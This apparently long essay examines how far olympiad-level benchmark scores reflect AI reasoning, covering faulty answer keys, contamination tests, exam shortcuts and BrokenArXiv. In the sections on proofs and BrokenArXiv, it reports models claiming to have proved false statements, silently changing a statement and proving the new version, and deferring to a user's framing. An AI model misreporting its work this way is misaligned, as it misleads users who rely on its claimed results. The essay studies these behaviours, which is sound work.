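Here $b$ is the difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ is the chance of matching the key by guessing, and $d$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For a sound item, $d$ is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged items where setting $d$ to 0 fitted the answers better than setting it to 1. A panel of strong language models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys.

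If a share $e$ of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores $1 - e$. On a 30-question exam with one wrong key, that score is 96.7%. A model can score higher only by giving the key's wrong answer, for instance because it has memorised the key.

The best measurements for contest problems come from Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. A mathematician on the team twice reviewed all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a widely used olympiad collection, and found 247 (5.6%) that a model could not solve as given or that a judge could not check against a short answer. Some lacked a necessary figure, and others asked for a proof while the answer key contained only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". One asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear anywhere in a particular HMMT contest.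 A model that earned nothing on these problems could score at most 94.4%.

This figure does not include wrong keys, which the review did not look for. Two mathematicians later examined 100 answers by GPT-5 on which two LLM judges had disagreed, and found that 11 of the keys were wrong or incomplete. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key listed four pairs but omitted (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. The judges disagreed on 338 answers, so at this rate about 37 keys would be faulty, or nearly 1% of the problems that remained after the review. The true rate could be higher, because the mathematicians didn't check answers on which the judges agreed. Even a 1% error rate would account for half the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 98%.

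Official exams have mistakes too. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports a few errors in the problem statements and solutions of the 2025 physics olympiad, which a Gemini model found and humans confirmed. The study used a corrected version of the exam, so its perfect score isn't strictly comparable with other groups' results on the original.

Faulty grading can do more damage than faulty keys. *ASyMOB* (2025) gives the example of an OlympiadBench answer, $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, that the key stores with a comma in the middle, so that software looks for two separate answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined 100 questions from PHYBench, a set of physics problems that range up to olympiad difficulty. The benchmark's software had rejected every answer that GPT-5.6 Sol gave to 56 of them. Physicists found that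 13 of these questions or keys were flawed, that the model had answered another 40 correctly, and that it had made real mistakes on only three. In one of the 40, the software rejected a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent expression $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

These faults also distorted the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions and used an LLM judge, Gemini scored 89.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.2%.

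### What the 2025 IMO showed

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham argued that the result revealed little about new abilities. His main evidence was the problems' difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, the US team's coach. Chen's scale goes up in steps of five, and 50 means "brutal".

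| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics with geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it in the usual human way |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it in the usual human way |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it in the usual human way |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

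An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 IMO had only one hard problem, which was one of three problems since 2000 that Chen rated 50.

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved on the 2025 exam. In May 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. A year earlier, AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in Lean, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof. If they had a 95% chance of solving each of the first five problems and a 2% chance of solving the sixth, then under the Rasch model the whole exam would provide about as much information about their ability as one problem they had an even chance of solving.

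Burnham also read the solutions and found no sign of unusual creativity. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive integers, and the obvious step of substituting prime numbers largely solves it. Problem 6 needed a new idea, abstraction and a long argument. A somewhat easier problem of the same kind would have been a better test.

The first of two weak points in this argument is that Chen rates difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, but no publicly available model solved it when MathArena ran the exam. A person can see that one of the lines must lie along a side of a triangle, then remove that line and work with a smaller case. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Burnham guesses that the experimental models just had more time to think, but solving this problem may have been a bigger advance than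 a rating of 5 suggests.

The other is Burnham's own forecast, written for Epoch AI before the contest, which gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a creative solution to any problem. Models then solved Problem 3. Burnham can fairly reply that Problem 3 is normally much harder than it was that year, but his forecast shows that the result was less expected before the contest than it seemed afterwards.

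Burnham did think the result was some evidence of reliability. Each experimental model submitted one solution per problem, and all five proofs were complete, with no logical gaps. This was impressive because no software could check proofs written in ordinary language, so the models had to judge for themselves whether an argument was sound. By contrast, in MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model at the time, wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament. MathArena repeated this four times, and even the model's best results included only partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. Still, the evidence for the experimental models' reliability is limited, because five out of five is compatible with failing up to 45% of problems at that level.

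### What evaluators can still measure

A test can still measure a model's reliability after the model has solved every kind of problem on it at least once. On the corrected PHYBench questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.4% at least once in four attempts, but its average score was 90.2%. The gap was wider on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions by subject experts, where it solved 91.4% at least once in four attempts and averaged 78.7%. This gap matters to anyone who uses a model's first answer without checking it.

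Tests that no longer rank the best models can still distinguish weaker ones. On the same corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 75.7%, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a faster open model, scored 51.1%. All three could use tools. The exam can therefore still be useful to developers of small models, even though it is almost useless for comparing the best ones.

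Two models with full marks may also differ in cost and time. Cline, for example, reported an IMO run that cost 12 cents. Cost and time are useful measures of efficiency, but they change quickly and are weaker evidence about reasoning. AlphaProof took several days on problems that students had four and a half hours to solve. Burnham considers this unimportant because engineers can usually speed up a system once it works.

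The quality of a proof is harder to measure, because the IMO gives a correct proof 7 points whether it is clumsy or elegant. AlphaProof's solution to the hardest problem it solved in 2024 was a long case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. Burnham argues that this laborious approach wouldn't work for most interesting mathematics, so the style of a proof may predict how a system would do in research better than the mark does. But style has no standard scale, and experts have to read the proofs to judge it.

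### Linking tests of different difficulty

When scores on one test near the ceiling, evaluators can place it on a common scale with harder tests. Epoch AI did this for mathematics contests in 2025 by combining Chen's ratings with those of Art of Problem Solving, a company that trains students for competitions. The first three AIME questions are rated 2 for difficulty, and the last two are rated 6. USAMO and IMO problems range from 7 to 9.

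Results at each difficulty level show where a model starts to fail more clearly than an overall score does. Public models solved more than 95% of problems up to difficulty 5. GPT-5 solved every problem at difficulty 6 at least once in four attempts but scored only 69% there, so it lacked reliability. No model had solved any problem at difficulty 9, but there were only two of these, and only four at difficulty 6. Epoch AI gave a public version of Deep Think ten attempts at each of two hard problems from the 2024 IMO, and it failed every time. Ten failures on a problem are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

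Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from models' results instead of expert ratings. If a model scores 95% on one test and 50% on another, the second test is 2.94 units harder under the Rasch model. If a new model then scores 72% on the harder test, its ability is 0.94 units higher than the first model's, and it should score about 98% on the easier test. Evaluators can repeat this step with harder and harder tests, as long as some models have taken both tests in each pair. Epoch AI's capabilities index applies the same idea to many benchmarks, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It can therefore compare an old model that has taken only easy tests with a new one that has taken only hard ones.

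The method assumes that a single ability explains performance on all the tests. If a model is much better at algebra than at chemistry, its place on the scale depends on which tests it took. Bad grading can also make a test look harder than it is. With its original grading software, PHYBench would have seemed far too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an index that relied on those scores would have overrated any model whose answers matched the expected format. Since the best models now solve entire IMO papers, contest problems can calibrate only the lower part of such a scale.

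## Could the models have seen the problems before?

Training can prepare a model for an exam in three ways. The training data may contain the exact problem, perhaps with its solution. The data may contain a close variant, such as the same problem with different numbers. Or the model may have practised on thousands of problems of the same general kind, as students do. Only the first two count as contamination. If contamination explains a high score, the model should score lower on new problems or on altered versions of old ones.

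### Reciting the test

The most direct check is to give a model the start of a problem and see whether it writes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on small open models from 2024. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, asks how many integers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, wrote a different question.

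The table shows how many problems two of the models completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Llama 3.1 8B, % |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (an easier contest than the AIME) | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The 2025 AIME took place after both models came out, so neither could have seen its problems, and a score of zero is expected. Llama serves as a control because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, it completed 10% of the 2025 AIME problems.

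These models are now outdated, but in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in November 2026 on four current open base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The team gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The team counted an item as leaked only if the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer matched.

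Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. None of the four reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong, and ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. This exaggerates the effect of the leak, because the model could probably have solved many of those problems anyway. But the test can also miss contamination, since a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the test on them and have to rely on new or altered problems instead.

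### Testing on new contests

Balunovic and colleagues ran models on each new contest within days of its publication. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME to check whether the models had seen the older problems before. Because one exam may have been easier, they used students' results to adjust for difficulty. For example, a model that matches the 90th percentile of students on the 2025 exam should also do so on the 2024 exam.

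Most models beat this expectation on the 2024 AIME by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, by nearly 60%. The difference was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and probably appears less often in training data. These results date from 2025 and depend on the assumption that exams that are harder for students are harder for models to the same degree.

A contest counts as new to a model only if it took place after the model's release, not just after its knowledge cutoff, the date on which its main training data are supposed to end. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025 and came out on 19 February 2026, and the IPhO theory exam fell between the two, on 21 July 2025. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* argues that the cutoff usually describes only pre-training, the first and largest stage. Developers later train the model on a smaller set of high-quality reasoning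 problems, which can be more recent. The study therefore warns that contamination may have contributed to its own perfect score.

Later training can bring in test material. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody, and it listed four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned rules of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

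If a model was released before the contest, that rules out most prior exposure to the problems, but not all. A company could update the model after the exam is published and before the model is tested, although Balunovic and colleagues consider a few days too short for current training methods. A model with web access could look up the answers. A new exam can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions online of 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 at HMMT.

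Most of those were easier problems, and they make little difference to the result. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out days before the 2025 AIME, scored 86.7%, or 26 out of 30. If it solved all eight familiar problems, it still solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%.

Evaluators can also keep questions secret, as Humanity's Last Exam does with some of its own. A secret test stays protected for longer than a public contest, but outsiders cannot check the questions or repeat the evaluation. Balunovic and colleagues add that the owners of a private test may give some companies more access than others. Writing new questions is also expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000.

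### Comparing scores before and after release

Another approach is to compare one model's scores on older and newer problems. A sudden drop at its training cutoff would suggest that the model was recalling the older problems, but it could have other causes.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with a training cutoff of July 2024 scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on the 2025 exam. Most of the gap came from problems where the model never finished reasoning. It finished on 62% of the old problems and got 90.3% of those right. It finished on 11 of the 30 new problems and got all 11 right.

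Recall shows up most clearly when the model did not finish but still gave the right answer. It did so on 6.6% of the unfinished old problems, which added about 2.5 points to the score of 58.5%. It did not do so on any of the 19 unfinished new problems, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the old rate would predict only about one such answer. Familiarity may also have helped the model finish more of the old problems, in which case 2.5 points underestimates its effect.

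More recent models show no sudden drop in competitive programming scores. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that their average scores changed gradually as it limited the problems to those from after each successive year. This is evidence against the models having memorized problems from one particular period, but a small amount of recall spread over many years would not cause a sudden drop either.

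Comparing different models by date is less reliable, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen a test. Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 69 older models this way in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On GSM8K, two ways of averaging the same results gave effects in opposite directions. The few models too old to have seen the test were also too weak for a fair comparison.

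The longest-running comparison comes from MathArena, which now takes its questions from new research papers and replaces them regularly. Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", which they interpret as a sign that their methods limit contamination. However, this finding concerns research questions, not olympiad problems. The questions are also only a few months old, so many may be missing from the tested models' training data even when the edition came out before the model. The group cites both contamination and saturation as reasons for retiring its olympiad benchmarks.

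### Altering the problem

Evaluators can also edit an old problem to help distinguish recall from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how. If an edit changes the meaning, a model relying on memory will tend to give the old answer. If an edit changes only the wording, a model that reasons should still get the problem right, while one that has memorised the text may fail.

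To check that this method can detect memorisation, *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) deliberately trained a model on Putnam problems, then tested it on 100 of the originals and on variations that could be solved the same way. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals, but only from 12% to 33% on the variations. The score on the variations was lower even before this training, which could mean that the model already knew some of the originals or that the variations were harder.

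The same uncertainty affects *SciDA* (2025), a set of 1,000 olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Annotators marked the quantities in each problem that could vary and wrote a program that calculates the answer for any values. The researchers tested fourteen models on the original numbers and on five sets of random numbers. On the random numbers, the models lost between 20% and 60% of their original scores.

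Some of that loss came from harder arithmetic. Exam writers tend to choose numbers that cancel neatly, and random numbers seldom do. Without a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run calculations, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 46.1% to 27.0%. With one, it fell from 49.8% to 38.3%, so better arithmetic removed about two-fifths of the drop. In *MathConstruct* (2025), a Google model solved nearly all the smallest versions of ten problems, but its accuracy declined as the numbers and the required answers grew.

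A better design includes a control set that goes through the same changes but is less likely to be in the training data. *VeRA* (2026) did this with 16 models. The control was Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the hardest on the AIME but less widely circulated. On new variants of the 2024 AIME problems, every model scored lower, by an average of 14.2 points. The drop was 13.2 points larger than on the control set (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.4).

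Scores fell about half as much on the 2025 AIME as on the 2024 one. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, scores fell by 12.8 points on the 2024 exam and 6.9 on the 2025 exam. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, the drops were 15.1 and 6.3. One would expect this pattern from recall, because the 2024 exam had been online for a year longer. Harder arithmetic would not explain the difference between the exams unless the 2024 problems happened to be more sensitive to a change of numbers.

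Tests that reword questions need a control too. Xiao and Cheng compared original and paraphrased questions from four general benchmarks. On one of them, HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. After correcting for this, they could detect most of the models deliberately trained on test questions. Among 47 public models, all now old, switching to the paraphrases hardly changed the ranking, but contamination can raise every model's score without changing their order.

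The best closed models depend little on the exact text of AIME problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote the 2024 and 2025 exams in 13 ways, including distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open models lost much more, and some scored zero on the most distorted versions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%. All the models did fairly well when the rewriting only substituted words, so the larger drops probably come more from trouble reading the distorted text than from lost recall. A model that can decode the text may still recognise the problem, so the small drops don't rule out memory.

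Whether a model still answers correctly after a problem is altered may depend more on the problem than on the model. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), four open models agreed in all 20 cases where two of them had results for the same problem. A problem's difficulty, measured by how long another model reasoned about it, also predicted the outcome. This suggests that difficulty, rather than recall, is the usual cause of failure, although models trained on much the same web pages could also agree because they memorised the same problems. The labelled set covered only 36 problems.

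### Close relatives in the training data

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They looked for examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test question, either by setting the same task or by supplying the key idea, and found at least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these near-duplicates.

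The team then measured how much such examples help. It split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Scores rose by about 20 points on both the trained half and the unseen half. When near-duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, which is about their natural frequency, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test did not rise, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it was a poor check.

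The experiment used small models and puzzles far from olympiad level, but it still shows a limit of testing models on new contests. If training on problems similar to old ones also helps with unseen problems of the same type, it will raise scores on a newly published contest too. Such a contest can rule out recall of its own problems, but not this kind of narrow skill.

### How much contamination can explain

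The *VeRA* result suggests that familiarity with the specific problems adds about 13 points to the average model's score on the 2024 AIME and about half that on the 2025 exam. Effects this large can easily change the order of models that score in the nineties, but they don't account for most of the score.

The best evidence on whether current scores reflect recall comes from exams held after the models came out. Some of the most prominent results come from earlier exams. GPT-5.5 came out after the 2026 AIME, HMMT and USAMO, so its near-perfect scores on them could partly reflect recall. But all the ScienceArena models came out before the 2026 IPhO, where six of them got almost full marks on theory. GPT-5.5, one of the six, did much worse on the 2025 paper, which it could have seen. The two papers differ in difficulty, but recall would have helped it on the older one. Gemini 4 Argon also got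 full marks on the problems from the 2026 IOI, which took place after it was trained.

Recall of the exact problems therefore cannot be the main reason for near-perfect scores in mathematics, physics or informatics. Recall is harder to rule out in biology, where the leading score of 95% comes from the 2023 IBO, an exam that had been public for more than two years before the first tested model came out. When *SciDA* changed the numbers in its problems, OpenAI's o3 also lost more of its score in biology than in any other subject, dropping from 82.3% to 49.7%. Testing the models on a biology olympiad held after their release would show how much of the 95% depends on memory.

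## How much of the score is exam technique?

Even on a problem it has not seen, a model can rely on features that nearly all exam problems share and most scientific questions lack. Each of the five features below allows a shortcut, and evaluators can remove each one.

| What an exam guarantees | Shortcut it allows | Test that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists, and any statement to prove is true | Never question the statement, and keep patching the argument | Ask for a proof of a false statement |
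| The solution is fairly short | Drop any approach that gets long | Set a theorem whose known proof is long |
| The necessary methods are on a syllabus | Try the standard methods in turn | Set research problems |
| The problem supplies all the necessary data and little else | Treat an unused condition as a hint | Add irrelevant data or remove something essential |
| The answer has a recognisable form | Work out small cases and guess the pattern | Require a full proof |

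Good students use these shortcuts too. Science exams often give a further hint by splitting a problem into parts, which may be one reason models score higher when they answer one part at a time.

Several researchers have changed the data that a problem supplies. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, altered 400 olympiad problems, partly to keep models from answering from memory. One problem, from a 2005 test to select the US team, described a family of $2n$ sets and asked for the largest possible size of each set in terms of $n$. The answer is $2n - 1$, which a model could guess from the cases $n = 2$ and $n = 3$. The new version fixes the number of sets at 50 and adds a list of random integers and a function, neither of which matters. Every model scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals. However, some alterations made the problems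 harder, so the drop doesn't show how much the models had relied on the simpler data in the originals.

Other tests remove a necessary condition from a word problem or add a contradictory one. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) reviews several of these tests and reports that leading models often gave wrong answers. It also criticizes the method because a question with missing or contradictory data has no clear right answer. Tests that require a proof or ask about false statements are cleaner and provide better evidence.

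### Guessing an answer from a pattern

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO concerns the expression

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^{k} + \binom{n}{1}^{k} + \cdots + \binom{n}{n}^{k}}{n+1}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ objects from $n$. Contestants had to find every positive whole number $k$ that makes the expression a whole number for every positive whole number $n$. For $n = 2$, the values of $\binom{2}{i}$ are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is $(2 + 2^k)/3$. This is a whole number only when $k$ is even, so no odd $k$ works.

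For the even value $k = 2$, the expression equals 2, 5, 14 and 42 as $n$ goes from 2 to 5. For $k = 4$, it equals 6, 41 and 362 as $n$ goes from 2 to 4. The natural guess is that every even $k$ works. This guess is correct and would earn full marks on a final-answer exam.

A proof has to cover every $n$. One way is to take a prime $p$ that divides $n + 1$, let $p^e$ be the highest power of $p$ that does so, and write

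$$\binom{n}{i} = \prod_{j=1}^{i}\left(\frac{n+1}{j} - 1\right)$$

If $p$ does not divide $j$, the factor for that $j$ leaves the same remainder as $-1$ on division by $p^e$. The other factors multiply to give $\binom{m}{\lfloor i/p \rfloor}$, where $m = (n+1)/p - 1$ and the brackets mean rounding down. So, apart from signs and multiples of $p^e$, the numbers for $n$ are the numbers for the smaller value $m$, each repeated $p$ times. An even power removes the signs, so the sum for $n$ is $p$ times the sum for $m$, plus a multiple of $p^e$. If the result already holds for $m$, then $p^{e-1}$ divides the sum for $m$, so $p^e$ divides the sum for $n$. The same argument works for every prime that divides $n + 1$, though nothing in the small cases suggests this approach.

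*Proof or Bluff?* tested eleven models on Problem 5, four times each, and none averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. QwQ correctly found that the answer was all even numbers, but entered only 2 because it wrongly claimed that the problem required a boxed answer. *Proof or Bluff?* attributes this habit to training that rewards a single boxed answer. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 made an arithmetic error. Even guessing from a pattern requires accurate arithmetic, and the model rejected $k = 4$ after adding up the case $n = 7$ incorrectly.

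### From answers to proofs

On the full 2025 USAMO, seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The other four, added after the first round of grading, scored between 8.0 and 12.6 points out of 42. Most of their points came from the two easiest problems.

The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution. Flawed logic was the most common type, and models often called a crucial step trivial. Some checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, as one might on an exam that grades only the final answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for example, proved a claim for one polynomial and then stated it for all polynomials. The models also almost always stated that they had solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 stated that it could not find a rigorous solution.

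Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared answers and proofs more systematically with IMO-Bench, a set of tests. It has 60 proof problems, half basic and half advanced, alongside the 400 final-answer problems. Human experts graded the proofs.

| Model | Final answers, % | Basic proofs, % | Advanced proofs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (2025 IMO version) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
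| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

The advanced proof problems are harder on average than the final-answer ones, which explains part of the gap between those two columns. The basic proofs are a better comparison because they go up only to medium IMO difficulty, while 115 of the 400 final-answer problems are as hard as the hardest on an IMO paper. Grok 4 still scored 26 points lower on the basic proofs than on the final-answer problems. Difficulty cannot explain that, so Grok 4 probably reached many of its correct answers without an argument a grader would accept.

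Deep Think did better on basic proofs than on final answers. Google used these tests while developing the model, so its lead over other companies' models may be inflated. But Deep Think also scored 61.1% on 18 new advanced problems written by IMO medallists, compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.

By the spring of 2026, the gap had nearly closed for the best models on problems of ordinary olympiad difficulty. GPT-5.5, for example, earned almost full marks on the 2026 USAMO. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.7% on IMO-Bench's basic proofs and 64.8% on the advanced ones, where GPT-5 had scored 20.0%.

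Smaller models can still score much higher on final answers than on proofs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 78.0% on IMO-Bench's final answers and 23.1% on its proofs. SU-01, a model of similar size, scored about the same on final answers (77.5%) but much higher on proofs (57.6%).

Guessing also affects research questions that have short answers. Dekoninck and colleagues took one such question from a December 2025 paper. It asks what share of the points in a network of one-way links one must remove, in the worst case, to break every loop, if each point has at most four links. In 89.6% of attempts, models answered 2/5, which comes from a familiar network of five points. The correct answer, 3/7, comes from a network of seven points. In the remaining attempts, models found that network but never correctly proved that no other network requires removing a larger share.

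### Asking for proofs of false statements

A student who reads "Prove that" in an exam can assume that the statement is true. To test models without this guarantee, Petrov and colleagues took problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model turn each one into a false but plausible statement. An IMO medallist revised the statements and discarded those that were too obviously false. One of the 501 problems came from the 2025 USAMO, where students had to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. In the altered version, the task is to prove that all its roots are real.

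GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, but still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1%. On the proof problems alone, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not, so weak mathematics is part of the explanation.

Another part of exam technique is deferring to the user. Even the small model Qwen3-4B disproved most of the false statements when asked to, but it "proved" 55.5% of them when the prompt presented them as true. This habit doesn't lower exam scores, because the statements an exam asks it to prove are true.

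### BrokenArXiv

Dekoninck and colleagues applied the same idea to research mathematics in BrokenArXiv, a benchmark they update monthly from new papers. In the first editions, a language model altered a true result from a paper's abstract to make it false.

One statement in the February 2026 edition concerned a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. The altered statement fails for four lights in a ring, and almost every model found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the error in only one of four attempts. In the others, it once claimed to prove the false statement and twice corrected it without saying so.

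All the models failed on another statement, a claim about spaces of every dimension from two upwards. It is true in two dimensions but false in three. Most models proved the two-dimensional case and asserted that the higher cases followed, the same kind of pattern-guessing that lost marks on the 2025 USAMO.

Since August 2026, the benchmark has used claims that mathematicians had made or asked about before a new paper disproved them. In one item, the model must try to prove that there is a finite group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. A language model finds such claims and checks that the paper refutes them, and a person reviews the results. The tested model can run calculations but has no internet access, so it cannot look up the paper.

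An LLM judge then gives each response a score:

| Points | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the false statement |
| 1 | Changes the statement without saying so and proves the new version |
| 2 | Admits that it changed the statement, that its proof is incomplete or that it cannot find a proof |
| 3 | Says that the statement is false |

If the changed statement still contradicts the paper's result, the response gets at most 1 point. The judge does not need to check difficult mathematics, because every claimed proof must be wrong. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

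A model that gave up on every question would score 66.7%, so any model that scores lower would have done better to say every time that it had no proof.

| Model | August, % | September, % | October, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

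GPT-6.1 Sol never presented a false statement as proved on the August set. The margin of error on its score implies about 56 responses, so its true rate of false proofs could still be as high as 5%. In September, it presented false statements as proved in 2 of 106 responses. The closely related GPT-6 Astra avoided this error very reliably, with no cases in 168 August responses, but it identified the statement as false in fewer than half of them (77). In the other 91, it answered that it could not prove the statement.

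Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case of exam success that did not carry over to another test. It got full marks on three years of the informatics olympiad, where every task has a solution. On BrokenArXiv, which has no such guarantee, it scored well below what a model would get by always giving up. The two tests differ in many other ways, including subject, so the missing guarantee may not be the only cause.

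Earlier in the year, Dekoninck and colleagues tried two ways to help models on the March edition. They first asked models whether each statement was true or false, using both the original and altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements but only 60.7% of the false ones, so it was still biased towards accepting statements even when asked whether they were true.

Letting models criticise and revise their proofs up to twice raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.8% to 34.8%. Models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof instead of questioning whether the statement was true. That makes sense in an exam, where a flaw in the proof is always the solver's mistake. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated the March edition.

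### Training a model for olympiads

Developers can train a model specifically for olympiad problems. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a recipe for doing this with a fairly small model. They started with P1-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that was already good at physics olympiads, and turned it into SU-01 in three stages of training:

1. The model learned to imitate about 338,000 worked solutions written by a stronger model. Some of these showed how to check a proof and repair it. In each pass through the data, the solutions that the model found least familiar came first.
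2. The model attempted 8,967 problems with checkable answers, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer.
3. A second model judged whole proofs, and training reinforced those it accepted. Failed proofs came back as repair exercises, and rare successes on hard problems came back as examples.

At test time, SU-01 can also write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it, for up to 30 rounds in each of ten runs. It accepts a proof only after the proof passes five checks in a row.

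With this procedure, SU-01 scored 35 out of 42 on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO, enough for gold on each. Without it, the scores were 21 and 15. Much of the score therefore depends on repeated checking, which human contestants have far less time to do.

Li and colleagues measured the model on IMO-Bench after each stage:

| Stage | Final answers, % | Basic proofs, % | Advanced proofs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
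| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for correct answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for sound proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

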